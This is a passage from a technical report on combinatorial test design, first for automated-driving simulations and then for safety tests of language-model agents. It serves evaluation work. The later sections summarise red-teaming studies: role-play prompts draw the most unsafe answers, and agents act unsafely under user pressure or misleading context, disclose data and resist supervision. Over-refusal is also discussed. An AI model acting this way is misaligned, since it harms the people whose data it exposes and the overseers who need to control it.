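Several of these studies start with an ontology, a structured list of the things in a domain, their attributes and the relations between them. According to *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner, 2023), engineers compile such ontologies from existing scenarios, functional descriptions, traffic guidelines and expert knowledge. One ontology in the review has separate layers for the road, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes such as construction sites, static and moving objects, and the environment.

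Researchers at Graz University of Technology and the engineering company AVL used ontologies to test automatic emergency braking, which brakes for the driver when a collision is imminent. *On the industrial application of combinatorial testing* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the whole process at a company, from building the ontology to running the tests. *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions* (Li, Tao and Wotawa, 2020) is a journal article that sets out the method.

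The fullest comparison with other methods comes from Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*. Their ontology covers seven classes of scenario from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the organisation that rates the safety of new cars in Europe. In one class, for example, a child steps into the road from behind an obstruction. A scenario can contain up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians, each with attributes such as starting speed and position. Four steps lead from the ontology to a test result:

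1. A conversion program turns each attribute of each possible road user into a factor and adds constraints. This produces the input model.
2. A generator builds a covering array from the input model. Each row is an abstract scenario.
3. Scripts translate each row into a file that the simulator can run.
4. The simulator runs the scenario, and the oracle checks whether the car hit anything.

Some of the constraints keep road users from overlapping, and others cover absent road users. If a scenario has only one pedestrian, for example, all seven factors that would describe a second pedestrian must be "NULL", which works like the void level for the office assistant's approval mode.

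*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of abstract scenarios, which may leave details open. The example has three factors: weather (sunny, rainy or cloudy), road (straight or T-junction) and manoeuvre (drive straight, turn left or make a U-turn). These give 18 combinations, of which 15 remain because a car can't turn left on a straight road. Nine scenarios, one for each pairing of weather and manoeuvre, are enough to include every permitted pair of values.

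To run a scenario in the "cloudy" category, the ComOpT software picks a cloudiness between 0.3 and 1.0 on the simulator's scale, rain between 0 and 0.1, and fog between 0 and 0.3. "Cloudy" therefore has the same numerical definition in every row, unlike "slangy" in the requests written for STELLAR.

A covering array can't include anything that the ontology omits, so a test suite can easily cover every pair in a thin ontology and still leave much of the domain untested. The braking ontology has no road layouts or traffic infrastructure, and Klück and colleagues warn that the failures they found might not occur once these are added. *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) notes that existing work has not addressed how completely an ontology covers its domain.

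### More crashes or more kinds of crash?

Klück and colleagues tested two prototype braking systems, AEB1 and AEB2, in an industrial simulator. On each system they ran one pairwise array of 978 tests, ten random sets of the same size, and ten sets of 897 to 1,024 tests generated by a guided search. All three methods used the same input model.

The search was a genetic algorithm that started from 40 random scenarios. Over five generations, it recombined and altered scenarios, favouring those with the lowest time-to-collision, which is the time left before two objects collide if both keep their course and speed. The researchers pooled six such searches to make each set. Because the pairwise array missed one kind of crash on AEB1, they also ran a 3-way array, which needed 21,418 tests.

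| Method | AEB1: tests with a crash | AEB2: tests with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Guided search (ten sets) | 19.9% | 42.1% |
| Random choice (ten sets) | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Pairwise array | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| 3-way array | 8.6% | 8.9% |

Guided search produced crashes five times as often as random choice on AEB1 and 12 times as often on AEB2. The pairwise array produced 36 crashes on AEB1, within the range of the ten random sets (29 to 52). On AEB2 it produced 77, more than any random set (18 to 49).

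A developer repairing a system may learn little from repeated crashes of the same kind, so the researchers distinguished five kinds: hitting the vehicle in front, and hitting either of the two pedestrians from the front or from the side. The next table shows how many of the ten search sets and ten random sets included each kind, and whether the single pairwise array did.

| Kind of crash | AEB1: search | AEB1: random | AEB1: pairwise | AEB2: search | AEB2: random | AEB2: pairwise |
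|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in front | 2 | 1 | no | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Pedestrian 1, front | 10 | 10 | yes | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Pedestrian 1, side | 10 | 10 | yes | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Pedestrian 2, front | 3 | 5 | yes | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Pedestrian 2, side | 8 | 2 | yes | 4 | 1 | yes |

The pairwise array found four of the five kinds of crash on AEB1 and all five on AEB2. Guided search sets found an average of 3.3 kinds on AEB1 and 3.4 on AEB2, while random sets averaged 2.8 and 3.1. Guided search tends to concentrate on scenarios where crashes are easy to cause. In one search set on AEB2, 548 of the 661 crashes were into the vehicle in front.

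This is the best evidence for covering arrays in the driving studies, and NIST, the US standards institute, lists the study among its examples of combinatorial testing for autonomous systems. But the advantage depends on very few tests. On AEB2, only one of the 978 pairwise tests hit pedestrian 2 from the front. The researchers ran only one pairwise array, so a different array for the same input model might have missed that crash. On AEB1, one of the ten search sets found all five kinds, but the pairwise array did not.

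The random tests also seem to have used a different mix of scenarios from the 3-way array. In 286 of the array's tests on AEB2 (1.3%), the car hit pedestrian 2 from the front. At that rate, the 9,780 random tests should have produced about 130 such crashes, but they produced none.

Part of the reason may be how the researchers drew the random tests. They picked a random value for each factor and then discarded every scenario that broke a constraint. They therefore kept a one-pedestrian scenario only if all seven values for the second pedestrian happened to be "NULL", so scenarios with few road users must have been very rare. This can't be the only reason, because the search chose the number of road users first and missed the same crash. Still, a random baseline that also chose the number of road users first would be a fairer comparison for the array.

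According to the paper's abstract, the 3-way array finds every kind of crash, which is true of the five kinds on these two systems. But it took 22 times as many tests as the pairwise array, and only two of its tests on AEB1 ended in a crash with the vehicle in front. That is about one in 10,700, close to the rate of one in 9,780 for randomly chosen tests. The ten random sets combined had less than half as many tests as the 3-way array, and they also found all five kinds of crash on AEB1, but only four on AEB2.

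Combinatorial coverage, the share of possible combinations that a set of tests contains, predicted the number of crashes poorly. The random sets contained on average 80% of the possible pairs and 34% of the three-way combinations, compared with 100% and 42% for the pairwise array. The search sets had the lowest coverage, at about 75% and 30%, and caused the most crashes.

### A covering array for colours and a search for speeds

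*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) presents Sim-ATAV, a framework that uses a covering array for categories, such as car colour, and a guided search for quantities, such as speed. It treats them differently because guided search works well when a small change in a value usually makes a small difference to the outcome, as with speed, and car colours have no such order.

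The car under test drove by camera alone, and a neural network had to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in the images. In the test scene, a pedestrian steps out on a one-way street with parked cars, crosses in front of the car and then turns back. The 13 discrete factors were the colour and model of each of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and the presence of fog. The three continuous factors were the starting position of the car under test, the position of one parked car and the pedestrian's walking speed. The researchers expected some combinations of object properties, such as a particular model in a particular colour, to confuse the network.

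The array uses four levels for each continuous factor. The 16 factors have 31.25 billion combinations of levels but only 2,562 pairs of levels, and 47 rows cover every pair.

The researchers looked for near misses and very gentle collisions, because ordinary collisions were easy to find with their simple controller. They gave each simulation a positive score if the car avoided everything and a negative score if it hit something, with larger negative values for faster impacts. The best test was the one scoring closest to zero. Such cases lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, and they are less likely to involve a collision that no driver could have avoided.

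Tuncali and colleagues compared three methods, each with 20 trials of 200 simulations:

- Random choice picked all 16 values at random in every simulation.
- Array plus random choice ran the 47 rows, kept the discrete values of the most promising ones, and tried random continuous values for the other 153 simulations.
- Array plus annealing did the same but searched the continuous values by simulated annealing, a method that mostly moves towards better scores but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

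Array plus annealing came closest to zero on average, followed by array plus random choice. In one of the array's rows, the network failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered round it in time. The search kept the colours and models the same and changed only the positions and the walking speed until the same detection failure led to a rear-end collision.

The comparison supports working in two stages, but it doesn't show that the first stage needs a covering array. The 200 random simulations would on average miss fewer than one of the 2,562 pairs, so better pair coverage can't explain why random choice did worse. The two-stage methods probably did better because they used three quarters of their simulations to refine promising cases. A proper control would start with 47 random rows and refine the best of them in the same way. Those rows would cover about 88% of the pairs,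 and the study didn't test whether missing the other 12% would matter.

### Fifteen scenarios for Baidu's Apollo

ComOpT applies a similar two-stage method to Apollo 6, Baidu's open-source driving software. The simulator gave Apollo the positions of other road users directly, so the experiments tested its planning and control but not its ability to recognise objects.

ComOpT chooses abstract scenarios one at a time, using an optimisation solver to find the permitted scenario that covers the most new pairs. By default it stops after 15 scenarios. It then searches a map of part of San Francisco for suitable places and creates three concrete versions of each scenario.

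In the second stage, ComOpT adds other vehicles to provoke a collision. If the car under test changed lanes after t seconds, the program can place a new vehicle in the neighbouring lane about v × t metres before the point of the lane change, where v is the new vehicle's speed, so that both arrive there at the same time. If the new vehicle arrives much too early, the program moves its starting position back, and if it arrives too late, the program moves it forward.

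Of the 45 concrete scenarios from the first stage, 39 showed a problem, but only five (11%) involved a collision or a dangerously small gap. Of the 273 altered scenarios with added vehicles, 243 showed a problem and 130 (48%) involved a collision or a dangerously small gap. Apollo sometimes failed to make a simple right turn because it had not changed lanes first, and it ran red lights when it still had room to stop.

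Li, Cheng and colleagues won the 2021 IEEE AI Autonomous Vehicle Testing Challenge with ComOpT, against more than 110 teams. They did not compare it with the same number of randomly chosen scenarios. Because 39 of the 45 scenarios had problems, almost any varied selection would have exposed some of them. The rise from 11% to 48% reflects the second stage, which places vehicles where a collision is likely. This rise is also an uncertain measure of Apollo's faults, because an added vehicle may brake abruptly, and a small gap counts as dangerous whichever vehicle caused it.

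### Which settings caused the crash?

When a row of an array ends in a crash, the engineer still has to find out which settings caused it. With 16 factors, one row contains 120 pairs and 560 three-way combinations, any of which could be the cause. Methods for combinatorial fault localisation use the other tests to narrow the list. For example, if "fog, white car" also occurs in a test without a crash, that pair alone can't be the cause. Some methods build the array with enough overlap for its results to identify the cause. Others choose further tests after seeing the first results.

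*Applying CT-FLA for AEB Function Testing* (2023) reports a feasibility study of this approach on simulated emergency-braking tests. The first results indicate that the methods can help identify combinations of settings that lead to crashes. Kampel (2025) describes the work in more detail in *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing*, as a case study on an AVL braking system, and believes it is the first use of such methods in the automotive field. The aim was to show engineers which settings matter so they could generate crash and near-crash scenarios more deliberately. Kampel describes the combinations as likely to result in a crash, so engineers still need to check them.

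Ji, Mak and colleagues (2024) point out that existing fault localisation methods mostly ignore what engineers already know about a system and don't estimate how likely each suspect combination is to have caused a failure. A long list of equally suspicious combinations can make debugging very laborious. Their alternative, BayesFLo, calculates a probability for each combination from the engineers' prior knowledge and the test results.

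Ruling out pairs as the cause of a crash also depends on repeatable outcomes. If a dangerous pair causes a crash only some of the time, a single test without a crash will wrongly rule it out. A driving simulator reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that repeated runs can have different outcomes, even in the same simulator.

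### How to divide the work between array and search

*Comparing two systematic approaches for testing automated driving* (2019), an early paper from the group behind the braking studies, proposes using combinatorial testing to find harmful interactions among preset values and search to find the critical values themselves. The array spreads the first tests over combinations of categories such as weather, road type and vehicle model. The search then adjusts speeds, distances and starting positions within a combination. This should also reduce the search's tendency to produce the same crash hundreds of times, because it has to start from different kinds of scenario.

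The tester still has to decide how many of the combinations to search. Sim-ATAV allowed at most 50 further simulations for each promising row, so its total of 153 was enough for a full search of only three rows. The fourth-best row got the remaining three, and every other row was simulated only once. A dangerous combination of colours was not searched further if its only test happened to include a harmless walking speed. Spreading the 153 simulations evenly would have given each row about three more, too few for a proper search. A tester who cares mainly about variety should therefore use fewer categories and search each combination for longer.

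Klück and colleagues also suggest choosing the test method by stage of development. Random tests may be enough for an immature system with many faults, guided search can find failures quickly during development, and combinatorial testing may suit the final assessment, when coverage of the input space matters most. Their experiment supports the distinction between speed and variety, but it used two prototypes and did not follow either through development.

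### Crashes that need more than t factors

A pairwise array includes every pair of parameter values, but a severe failure may require four or five particular values at once. Tuncali and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that testers typically use covering arrays to supplement other techniques, such as uniform random testing. The reply is fair, but it means they cannot claim that an array is sufficient by itself. An array is then useful only if it finds failures that the other techniques would miss.

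In the studies of ordinary software that Tuncali and colleagues cite, combinations of two to four inputs account for more than 90% of failures. Klück and colleagues cite evidence that a strength t between four and six is enough to reveal all failures in such software, but they say the strength needed for driving functions remains an open question. A tester has to choose t before building an array, so an earlier paper from their group, *Analysing experimental results* (2021), used search results from two braking systems to examine how many parameters a crash requires.

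Timing makes the problem worse, because whether a car hits a pedestrian depends on both their speeds and both their starting distances. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and starts 40 metres from the point where a pedestrian will cross. It arrives after four seconds and, if it is five metres long, takes half a second to pass. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second reaches the car's path during that half second only if they start within a strip about 75 centimetres wide, roughly six metres from the path. A pairwise array might not have a row that combines the four values needed for a collision, and if the levels are coarse, an array of any strength might not have one.

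A tester can avoid some of this by choosing a better factor. ComOpT calculates the starting position that makes two vehicles meet, rather than relying on chance to find the right combination of speed and distance. Similarly, a tester could replace the pedestrian's starting distance in the input model with an arrival gap, whose levels might be "one second before the car", "at the same time" and "one second after". A pairwise array would then test a simultaneous arrival with every type of weather and every vehicle model. This works better for some scenes than others. According to *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems*, the usual way of describing scenarios, in which a trigger sets off an action, suits simple braking tests but not several road users who act at the same time.

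The crash percentages from a covering array don't estimate how often a car would crash on real roads. On AEB2, the same software crashed in 3.5% to 42.1% of tests, depending on how the researchers chose the tests. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) describes accidents as rare and difficult to reproduce, and calls for representative benchmarks with statistical analysis to evaluate normal driving. A covering array can't replace such a benchmark because it includes rare and common combinations alike.

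### What an agent's sandbox shares with a driving simulator

Covering arrays are easier to use in driving tests because these tests have a simulator, a clear oracle and a declared operating domain. Testers can get some of these for an agent built on a language model by running it in a sandbox, a closed environment with imitation tools and data.

The sandbox does much of what a simulator does. Testers can reset it before each row, serve the same stored pages and let the agent delete files without harming anyone. But the agent behaves less repeatably than a car's braking controller.

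*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes collisions with obstacles as a typical failure in driving tests. When a language agent's failure is also an action, such as a forbidden tool call, a fixed rule can detect it as easily as a collision. But testers need a person or a judge model to assess whether a written answer gives harmful advice.

Even for actions, the sandbox has no natural equivalent of time-to-collision. If a car stops half a second before impact, a search can use that near miss to choose its next test. When an agent doesn't send a forbidden email, testers have no similar measure of how close it came to sending it. They can use a judge model to score safety, as the guided search on unsafe replies did, but the search may then exploit the judge's mistakes.

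Automated driving systems and language model agents differ most in their operating domains. Tang and colleagues explain that designers restrict many automated driving systems to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Li, Cheng and colleagues took their road types from a map and excluded roundabouts because the map had none. The vendor of an office assistant can similarly list the assistant's languages, tools and permissions, but has no comparable source for the tasks that users will give it.

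## Can a covering array generate test scenarios for agents?

The tasks that users give an office assistant share features, such as their urgency and the user's authority to order them, and a tester can use these as factors, much as driving engineers do with the features of a road scene. A covering array built from such features gives one short brief per row, and a language model can write each brief out as a task. The method has six steps:

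1. Choose the scenario factors and their levels.
2. Build the array.
3. Have a language model write each row as a concrete task, together with the documents and tools that the agent will find.
4. Check that the text carries every level in its row.
5. Run the agent on the task in a sandbox.
6. Judge whether the agent caused the harm.

### From a row to a scenario

Past failures are a good source of factors. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, examined 170 test runs in which an agent had acted unsafely. They put 48 down to weak reasoning about authority, 40 to pressure from the user, 29 to a misread context and 26 to poor reasoning about consequences. A small input model for the office assistant could therefore have these five factors:

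- Task domain: purchasing, personnel, customer support or shared files
- Kind of harm: personal data disclosed, records lost, money misspent or a false record made
- Step at which harm can arise: when the agent plans (it may misread the request), reads (a document may mislead it) or acts (a tool call may go too far)
- User's authority: an approver, a requester who needs somebody else's approval, or an outsider
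- Urgency: no deadline, or a deadline within the hour

These levels give 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations and 101 pairs. Each of the 16 pairings of a domain with a kind of harm needs its own row, and 16 rows are enough to cover all 101 pairs. A tester would normally build the array with a generator such as ACTS or PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. Each cell in the following array is one scenario.

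| | Data disclosed | Records lost | Money misspent | False record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | plan; approver; no deadline | read; outsider; deadline | act; requester; no deadline | read; requester; deadline |
| Personnel | read; requester; no deadline | plan; approver; deadline | plan; outsider; no deadline | act; approver; deadline |
| Customer support | act; outsider; deadline | act; approver; no deadline | plan; requester; deadline | read; outsider; no deadline |
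| Shared files | plan; requester; deadline | act; requester; no deadline | read; approver; deadline | plan; outsider; no deadline |

Take the cell for personnel and disclosed data, where the harm arises at the reading step, the user is a requester and there is no deadline. A language model might turn it into this task:

> Priya is organising the office picnic, which is two months away. She asks the assistant to email the caterer a list of her colleagues' food allergies. The allergies are in the personnel files, and only the personnel manager can release them. In the same folder, the assistant finds a note: "Fine to share with event organisers." The note dates from last year's picnic and refers to a list of first names.

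The old note looks like permission, so the danger arises at the reading step. The brief must also state that the safe course is to ask the personnel manager, and that emailing information about any allergy before the manager agrees counts as a failure. Jia and colleagues include similar details in their specifications, such as the limits of the agent's authority and its safe and risky courses of action.

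To check the text in step 4, a second model reads it without seeing the row and picks a level for each factor. If it picks "approver" for Priya, the text needs rewriting, because a single wrong level changes four of the ten pairs in the row.

In step 6, a fixed rule can detect the forbidden email. The tester should also record whether the agent did the permitted part of the task, since an agent that refuses everything will pass every row. Jia and colleagues found that safer models generally completed more of their tasks, but models with similarly low rates of unsafe behaviour could differ a lot in how often they refused unnecessarily.

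Sixteen scenarios chosen at random would include about 79 of the 101 pairs on average, about 22 fewer than the array. This advantage disappears in a large test suite, as it did in the trial on unsafe replies. A covering array is therefore useful when each scenario takes a lot of work, for example because a specialist has to check the story and read the whole run.

### Every combination of three features

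Published generators mostly produce more tests, and none of the three discussed here relies on a covering array to reduce the number of tests. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) crossed 14 safety categories, such as financial crime, with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. GPT-3.5 wrote three prompts for each of the 420 combinations, for a total of 1,260. The paper mentions pairwise selection as an option for larger sets of features, but its experiments used every combination.

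A pairwise version would need at least 14 × 6 = 84 combinations to pair every category with every style. Those 84 are enough, because the five persuasion techniques can be spread across them so that each technique appears with every category and every style. With three prompts for each combination, the set would shrink from 1,260 prompts to 252.

Ugarte and colleagues ran the prompts on seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and used GPT-3.5 as the judge. The version of the generator that could search recent news drew 1,126 unsafe answers from 8,820 attempts, or 13%. They report nearly twice as many unsafe answers as from the same number of prompts in an existing dataset. But they also gave the generator 20 examples per category that had already drawn unsafe answers from GPT-3.5, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from covering the combinations.

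Role-play was the most effective style, followed by technical language. The persuasion techniques made little difference, but crossing them with the other two features multiplied the number of prompts by five. The researchers report failures for each feature separately, so we can't tell whether particular combinations were dangerous. They also tested single prompts to chat models, with no tools to misuse.

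### Coverage by selection

ForesightSafety-SAGE is closer to the method described here because it writes complete tasks for agents and runs them with simulated tools. It starts from a list of 16 risk subcategories, such as "objective drift", in which an agent gradually abandons its original goal. For each subcategory, experts write seven full scenarios, and GPT-5.4 expands these into 100 candidates.

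Claude Opus 4.7 then scores the candidates, and those with serious flaws drop out. Next, the selection must include the main ways this kind of failure can happen. Finally, the program picks the 60 best candidates while limiting how many have similar domains, themes or tool behaviour. With the experts' seven, this makes 67 scenarios per subcategory and 1,072 in all.

This procedure spreads the scenarios out, but it doesn't guarantee any particular combination. For example, objective drift might occur only under time pressure, and some kinds of tool might never appear with some levels of authority. A tester could label the 1,072 scenarios afterwards and look for missing pairs, but a covering array would include every pair from the start.

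Jia and colleagues ran each scenario in two authority contexts. In one, they told the agent that it was trusted to work independently within normal operations, and in the other they stressed that actions outside normal operations were prohibited. With 12 models, this made 25,728 runs of up to four turns each, in which GPT-5.4 also played a user who pressured the agent.

On average, 47.1% of the runs were unsafe. The two Claude models stayed below 10%, and Llama-3.3-70B exceeded 80%. Agents did worst when the context was misleading, as in the picnic scenario, with 77.9% of runs unsafe. They did better where the limits were explicit, such as when a user told them to stop. In a test of 180 scenarios with five models, raising the conversation limit from four turns to ten increased the share of unsafe runs from 43.3% to 49.4%.

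The warning reduced unsafe behaviour for most models, but it helped less with misleading context and related failures than with overstepped authority. The researchers could see this difference because they ran every scenario with both instructions.

### Search that looks for new failures

The diversity-guided search of Sorokin and colleagues also works from a list of features. It rewards tests that differ from those in its archive, and in each round it replaces some of the tests that haven't exposed a failure. One version draws the replacements at random, while a "greedy" version samples several candidates and keeps the one furthest from the archive.

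The next table compares the greedy version of this search with the study's 4-way design, which serves as a baseline, and with random choice. The figures are averages over the models tested with each system. Variety is again the share of groups of similar failures that each method reached, but this time the researchers drew the same number of failures from each method.

| System | Failures: greedy search | Failures: 4-way | Failures: random | Groups: greedy search | Groups: 4-way | Groups: random |
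|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, malicious requests | 120 | 83 | 77 | 58% | 61% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 91 | 48 | 50 | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 147 | 122 | 125 | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Car controls, open-source | 50 | 57 | 25 | 50% | 28% | 54% |
| Car controls, BMW | 147 | 138 | 144 | 96% | 95% | 96% |

On the first three systems, greedy search found more failures than the 4-way design, which did about as well as random choice. On the open-source car controls, the 4-way design found more than twice as many failures as random choice and slightly more than greedy search. The original search, which ignores diversity, found the most, at 90.

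The car-control requests combine exact settings, such as an open rear window and low seat heating. This may be why systematic combination helped more there than with vague levels such as "slangy". But the failures it found were similar to one another, covering only 28% of the groups, and it had no advantage over random choice on BMW's own version of the system.

Sorokin and colleagues ran about 900 tests in each two-hour search, all of them single requests, and left longer dialogues to future work. An agent scenario with several turns and tool calls takes longer to run. If a tester can run only a few dozen scenarios, a search has few results to guide it, and spreading the runs over the listed features is a sensible alternative. No published study has compared the two approaches on agent scenarios with so few runs.

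### Wording beyond the listed factors

Two texts written from the same row can differ in length, tone, names and many other details that the array doesn't control. A failure in the picnic scenario may have more to do with allergies sounding harmless than with Priya's authority. The writer may also leave out one of the row's levels. Two domain experts reviewed 50 navigation requests written for the diversity study and judged 93.5% of them valid on average. If each of the 16 agent scenarios had the same chance of being valid, all 16 would be valid only about a third of the time. The real chance could be lower, because agent scenarios have more details to get wrong.

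The best remedy is to move levels out of the prose and into the sandbox, where a program can check them exactly. A staff directory can record who may release personnel data, and a calendar can hold the date of the picnic. For levels that stay in the prose, the tester can give the writer a fixed template and ask for three different stories per row, as Ugarte and colleagues did with their three prompts. If an agent repeatedly fails in one story but not in the other two, the cause is probably a detail that the array doesn't specify.

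Later messages in the conversation need the same care. In one scenario from ForesightSafety-SAGE, an assistant handles a building permit while a fire-safety inspection is outstanding, and the simulated user remarks that the deadline is close. If the row specified "no deadline", this remark would change the scenario partway through the test. The tester should script the follow-up messages or have the second model check the full conversation as well as the opening task.

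### Rows that make poor stories

An array also includes combinations that no writer would choose. In the table of 16 scenarios, the cell for personnel and misspent money has an outsider as the user, but somebody outside the company has no obvious reason to give instructions to its personnel assistant. A language model will write a story for this combination anyway, but the agent may recognize that the situation is artificial and behave differently.

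A constraint can exclude the pair "personnel, outsider". A different cell must then cover the case in which an outsider causes money to be misspent. The purchasing cell can do this, so the total stays at 16. But the excluded pair is odd but possible, because an outsider could send an email that the personnel assistant reads, and attackers look for such openings. The tester should first try to reword the level, and forbid the pair only if no believable story exists.

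Constraints belong in the input model before the array is built, because removing values afterwards could leave some pairs uncovered. The program in the diversity study applies constraints after it has chosen a combination. For example, if a request concerns a car repair shop, the program removes the type of food. This does no harm in a search, which tries another combination next. For malicious requests, the researchers set no constraints because they saw no clear conflicts that they could exclude without introducing bias.

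Language models can write believable agent scenarios when they choose the details themselves. Two annotators rated 160 of the generated scenarios in ForesightSafety-SAGE for realism, correct risk label and tool quality, and 95.9% of their ratings were acceptable on all three counts. The rate would probably be lower for scenarios generated from a covering array, because each row dictates which details the model must combine. The annotators also spent only two hours each, an average of 45 seconds per scenario.

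### Judges that raise false alarms

A judge model can miss a violation or report one that didn't happen, and the tester may have given it the wrong question to begin with. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) took 56 safety claims from the Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 system cards, in which the developers describe each model's behaviour and risks. Only 29 could be tested by prompting. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider can't repeat.

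The researchers then looked for prompts that would test these 29 claims in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. They selected 97 prompts on the right topics, but these tested only 17 of the claims. Refusal was a suitable criterion for just 11 of the 29. For example, a case of compliance doesn't contradict a system card's claim that a model occasionally complies with extreme misuse. A scenario row therefore needs its own criterion, written before the run, such as "no allergy leaves the company without the manager's approval".

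Both models refused over 95% of the original 97 prompts. Moshood and colleagues then produced 1,836 variants by replacing words, paraphrasing and making similar changes, and had three judge models vote on the answers. The judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with a variant. People checked all 312 and confirmed only 19. In 159 cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent. In many of the others, the model hadn't really complied.

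The flawed variants were rare overall but common among the apparent failures. In a separate sample of 150 variants, 134 (89%) still had the original harmful intent, compared with 88 (28%) of the 312 apparent failures. This is because when a rewording accidentally makes a request harmless, the model answers it, and the judges count the answer as a failure. Checking a sample of scenarios before the test is therefore not enough, and somebody has to compare every reported failure with its text and its row.

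The 19 confirmed cases still matter because they contradicted six of the nine claims for which the prompt was suitable and refusal was a suitable criterion. People checked only the cases the judges had reported, so the study may have missed other failures. With 16 rows, a tester can read every run, including those the judge passed.

False alarms can distort results even when the judge is fairly accurate. In a test on 706 answers, ASTRAL's judge wrongly flagged 2.4% of the safe ones and missed 9.2% of the unsafe ones. If the same rates held in the main experiment, where most answers were safe, about 190 of the 1,126 reported failures would be false alarms.

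For agents, a fixed rule about tool calls avoids part of the problem. In ForesightSafety-SAGE, the verdicts from such a rule matched those of the four judge models in 81% to 85% of runs. The rule missed some unsafe behaviour that involved no forbidden call, particularly when agents resisted supervision. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. Pairs of annotators agreed on 80% of the 160 runs they checked, and individual annotators agreed with the main judge on 78%.

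### One joint array or two crossed ones?

The tester still has to combine the scenarios with the product's settings. The array for the office assistant's eight settings has 24 rows, and the array for the scenarios has 16. The tester can put all 13 factors into a joint array, in which each row specifies both the settings and the scenario. The tester can also cross the two arrays by running every scenario with every row of settings, which takes 24 × 16 = 384 runs.

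The table below compares the work required, assuming five minutes per judgement, as IBM's researchers did for their own method. The number of texts includes translations, because the assistant has six languages. Crossing requires all 16 scenarios in all six languages, but a joint array requires each text only in the language of its row. The figures for joint arrays are minimums.

| Design | Texts | Runs | Hours of review | Combinations certain to occur |
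|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint array, pairwise | 24 | 24 | 2 | Any two levels |
| Joint array, 3-way | 96 | 96 | 8 | Any three levels |
| Two crossed pairwise arrays | 96 | 384 | 32 | Any two settings with any two scenario features |

Suppose the assistant discloses data only when it is working in Hindi with email on, reads a misleading document and serves a user who lacks the authority to approve. This failure depends on two settings and two scenario features, so the crossed design always includes the combination, while the joint arrays might not. But the crossed design can miss a failure that depends on three settings, such as Hindi, the Default preset and a browser. The 3-way joint array includes every combination of three settings.

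Crossing also keeps the scenarios constant. In a joint array, the Hindi and English rows contain different scenarios, so a difference between the languages may come from the scenarios. In a crossed design, both languages get the same 16 scenarios. Jia and colleagues had this advantage because they ran each scenario with both instructions. Giving each scenario only one instruction would have halved the number of runs, but they would then have compared the instructions on different scenarios.

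Many crossed runs are wasted, however. The picnic scenario can go wrong only if the agent can send email, and email is on in six of the 24 rows of settings. In the other 18, the agent can't fail this way, so a clean result is no evidence of good judgement. A joint array can avoid such runs with a constraint that scenarios about email require the email tool.

For a first look at a new product, the pairwise joint array is the option that requires the fewest runs, provided that the tester follows up each failure by changing one level at a time in the same story. If the tester already suspects a particular setting, running every scenario at each level of that setting makes more sense. For example, running all 16 scenarios under the three approval modes, with everything else fixed and the necessary tools on, takes 48 runs.

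## Can combinatorial coverage show what a safety test suite leaves out?

A tester who already has several hundred safety tests can use the mathematics of covering arrays to find the gaps in them. The tester labels each test with the levels of an input model, counts the t-way combinations that occur in at least one test, and divides by the number that could occur:

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

D is the set of tests, Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in those tests, Uₜ is the set of all permitted t-way combinations, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". The result is the combinatorial coverage of the tests, which is 100% for a covering array of strength t.

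### A benchmark with every level and half the pairs

Suppose a benchmark for the office assistant has 200 tasks, each with one language, one tool and one kind of harm.

| Language | Tool | Harm | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Email | Data disclosed | 60 |
| English | Email | Money misspent | 20 |
| English | Files | Records lost | 50 |
| English | Browser | Money misspent | 40 |
| English | Browser | False record | 10 |
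| Hindi | Email | Data disclosed | 15 |
| Swahili | Files | Records lost | 5 |

The developers could truthfully advertise three languages, three tools and four kinds of harm, because each appears in at least one task. But the benchmark contains only 5 of the 9 possible pairs of language and tool, 6 of the 12 pairs of language and harm, and 5 of the 12 pairs of tool and harm. Its pair coverage is therefore 16 out of 33, or 48%. Its 3-way coverage, which counts combinations of language, tool and harm, is 7 out of 36, or 19%. For example, no task uses the browser in Hindi or Swahili, and no task risks disclosing data through the file tool.

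Eight more tasks would cover all 17 missing pairs. Four would be in Hindi: email with lost records, files with misspent money, files with a false record, and browser with disclosed data. The other four would be in Swahili: email with a false record, email with misspent money, files with disclosed data, and browser with lost records. Another 200 tasks like the existing ones would cover none of these pairs.

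Full coverage can be the wrong target if customers rarely or never use some of the permitted combinations. The tester can then compare the benchmark with a sample of real use. Set difference coverage is the share of combinations in one data set, A, that are absent from another, B:

SDCCₜ(A \ B) = |Aₜ \ Bₜ| / |Aₜ|

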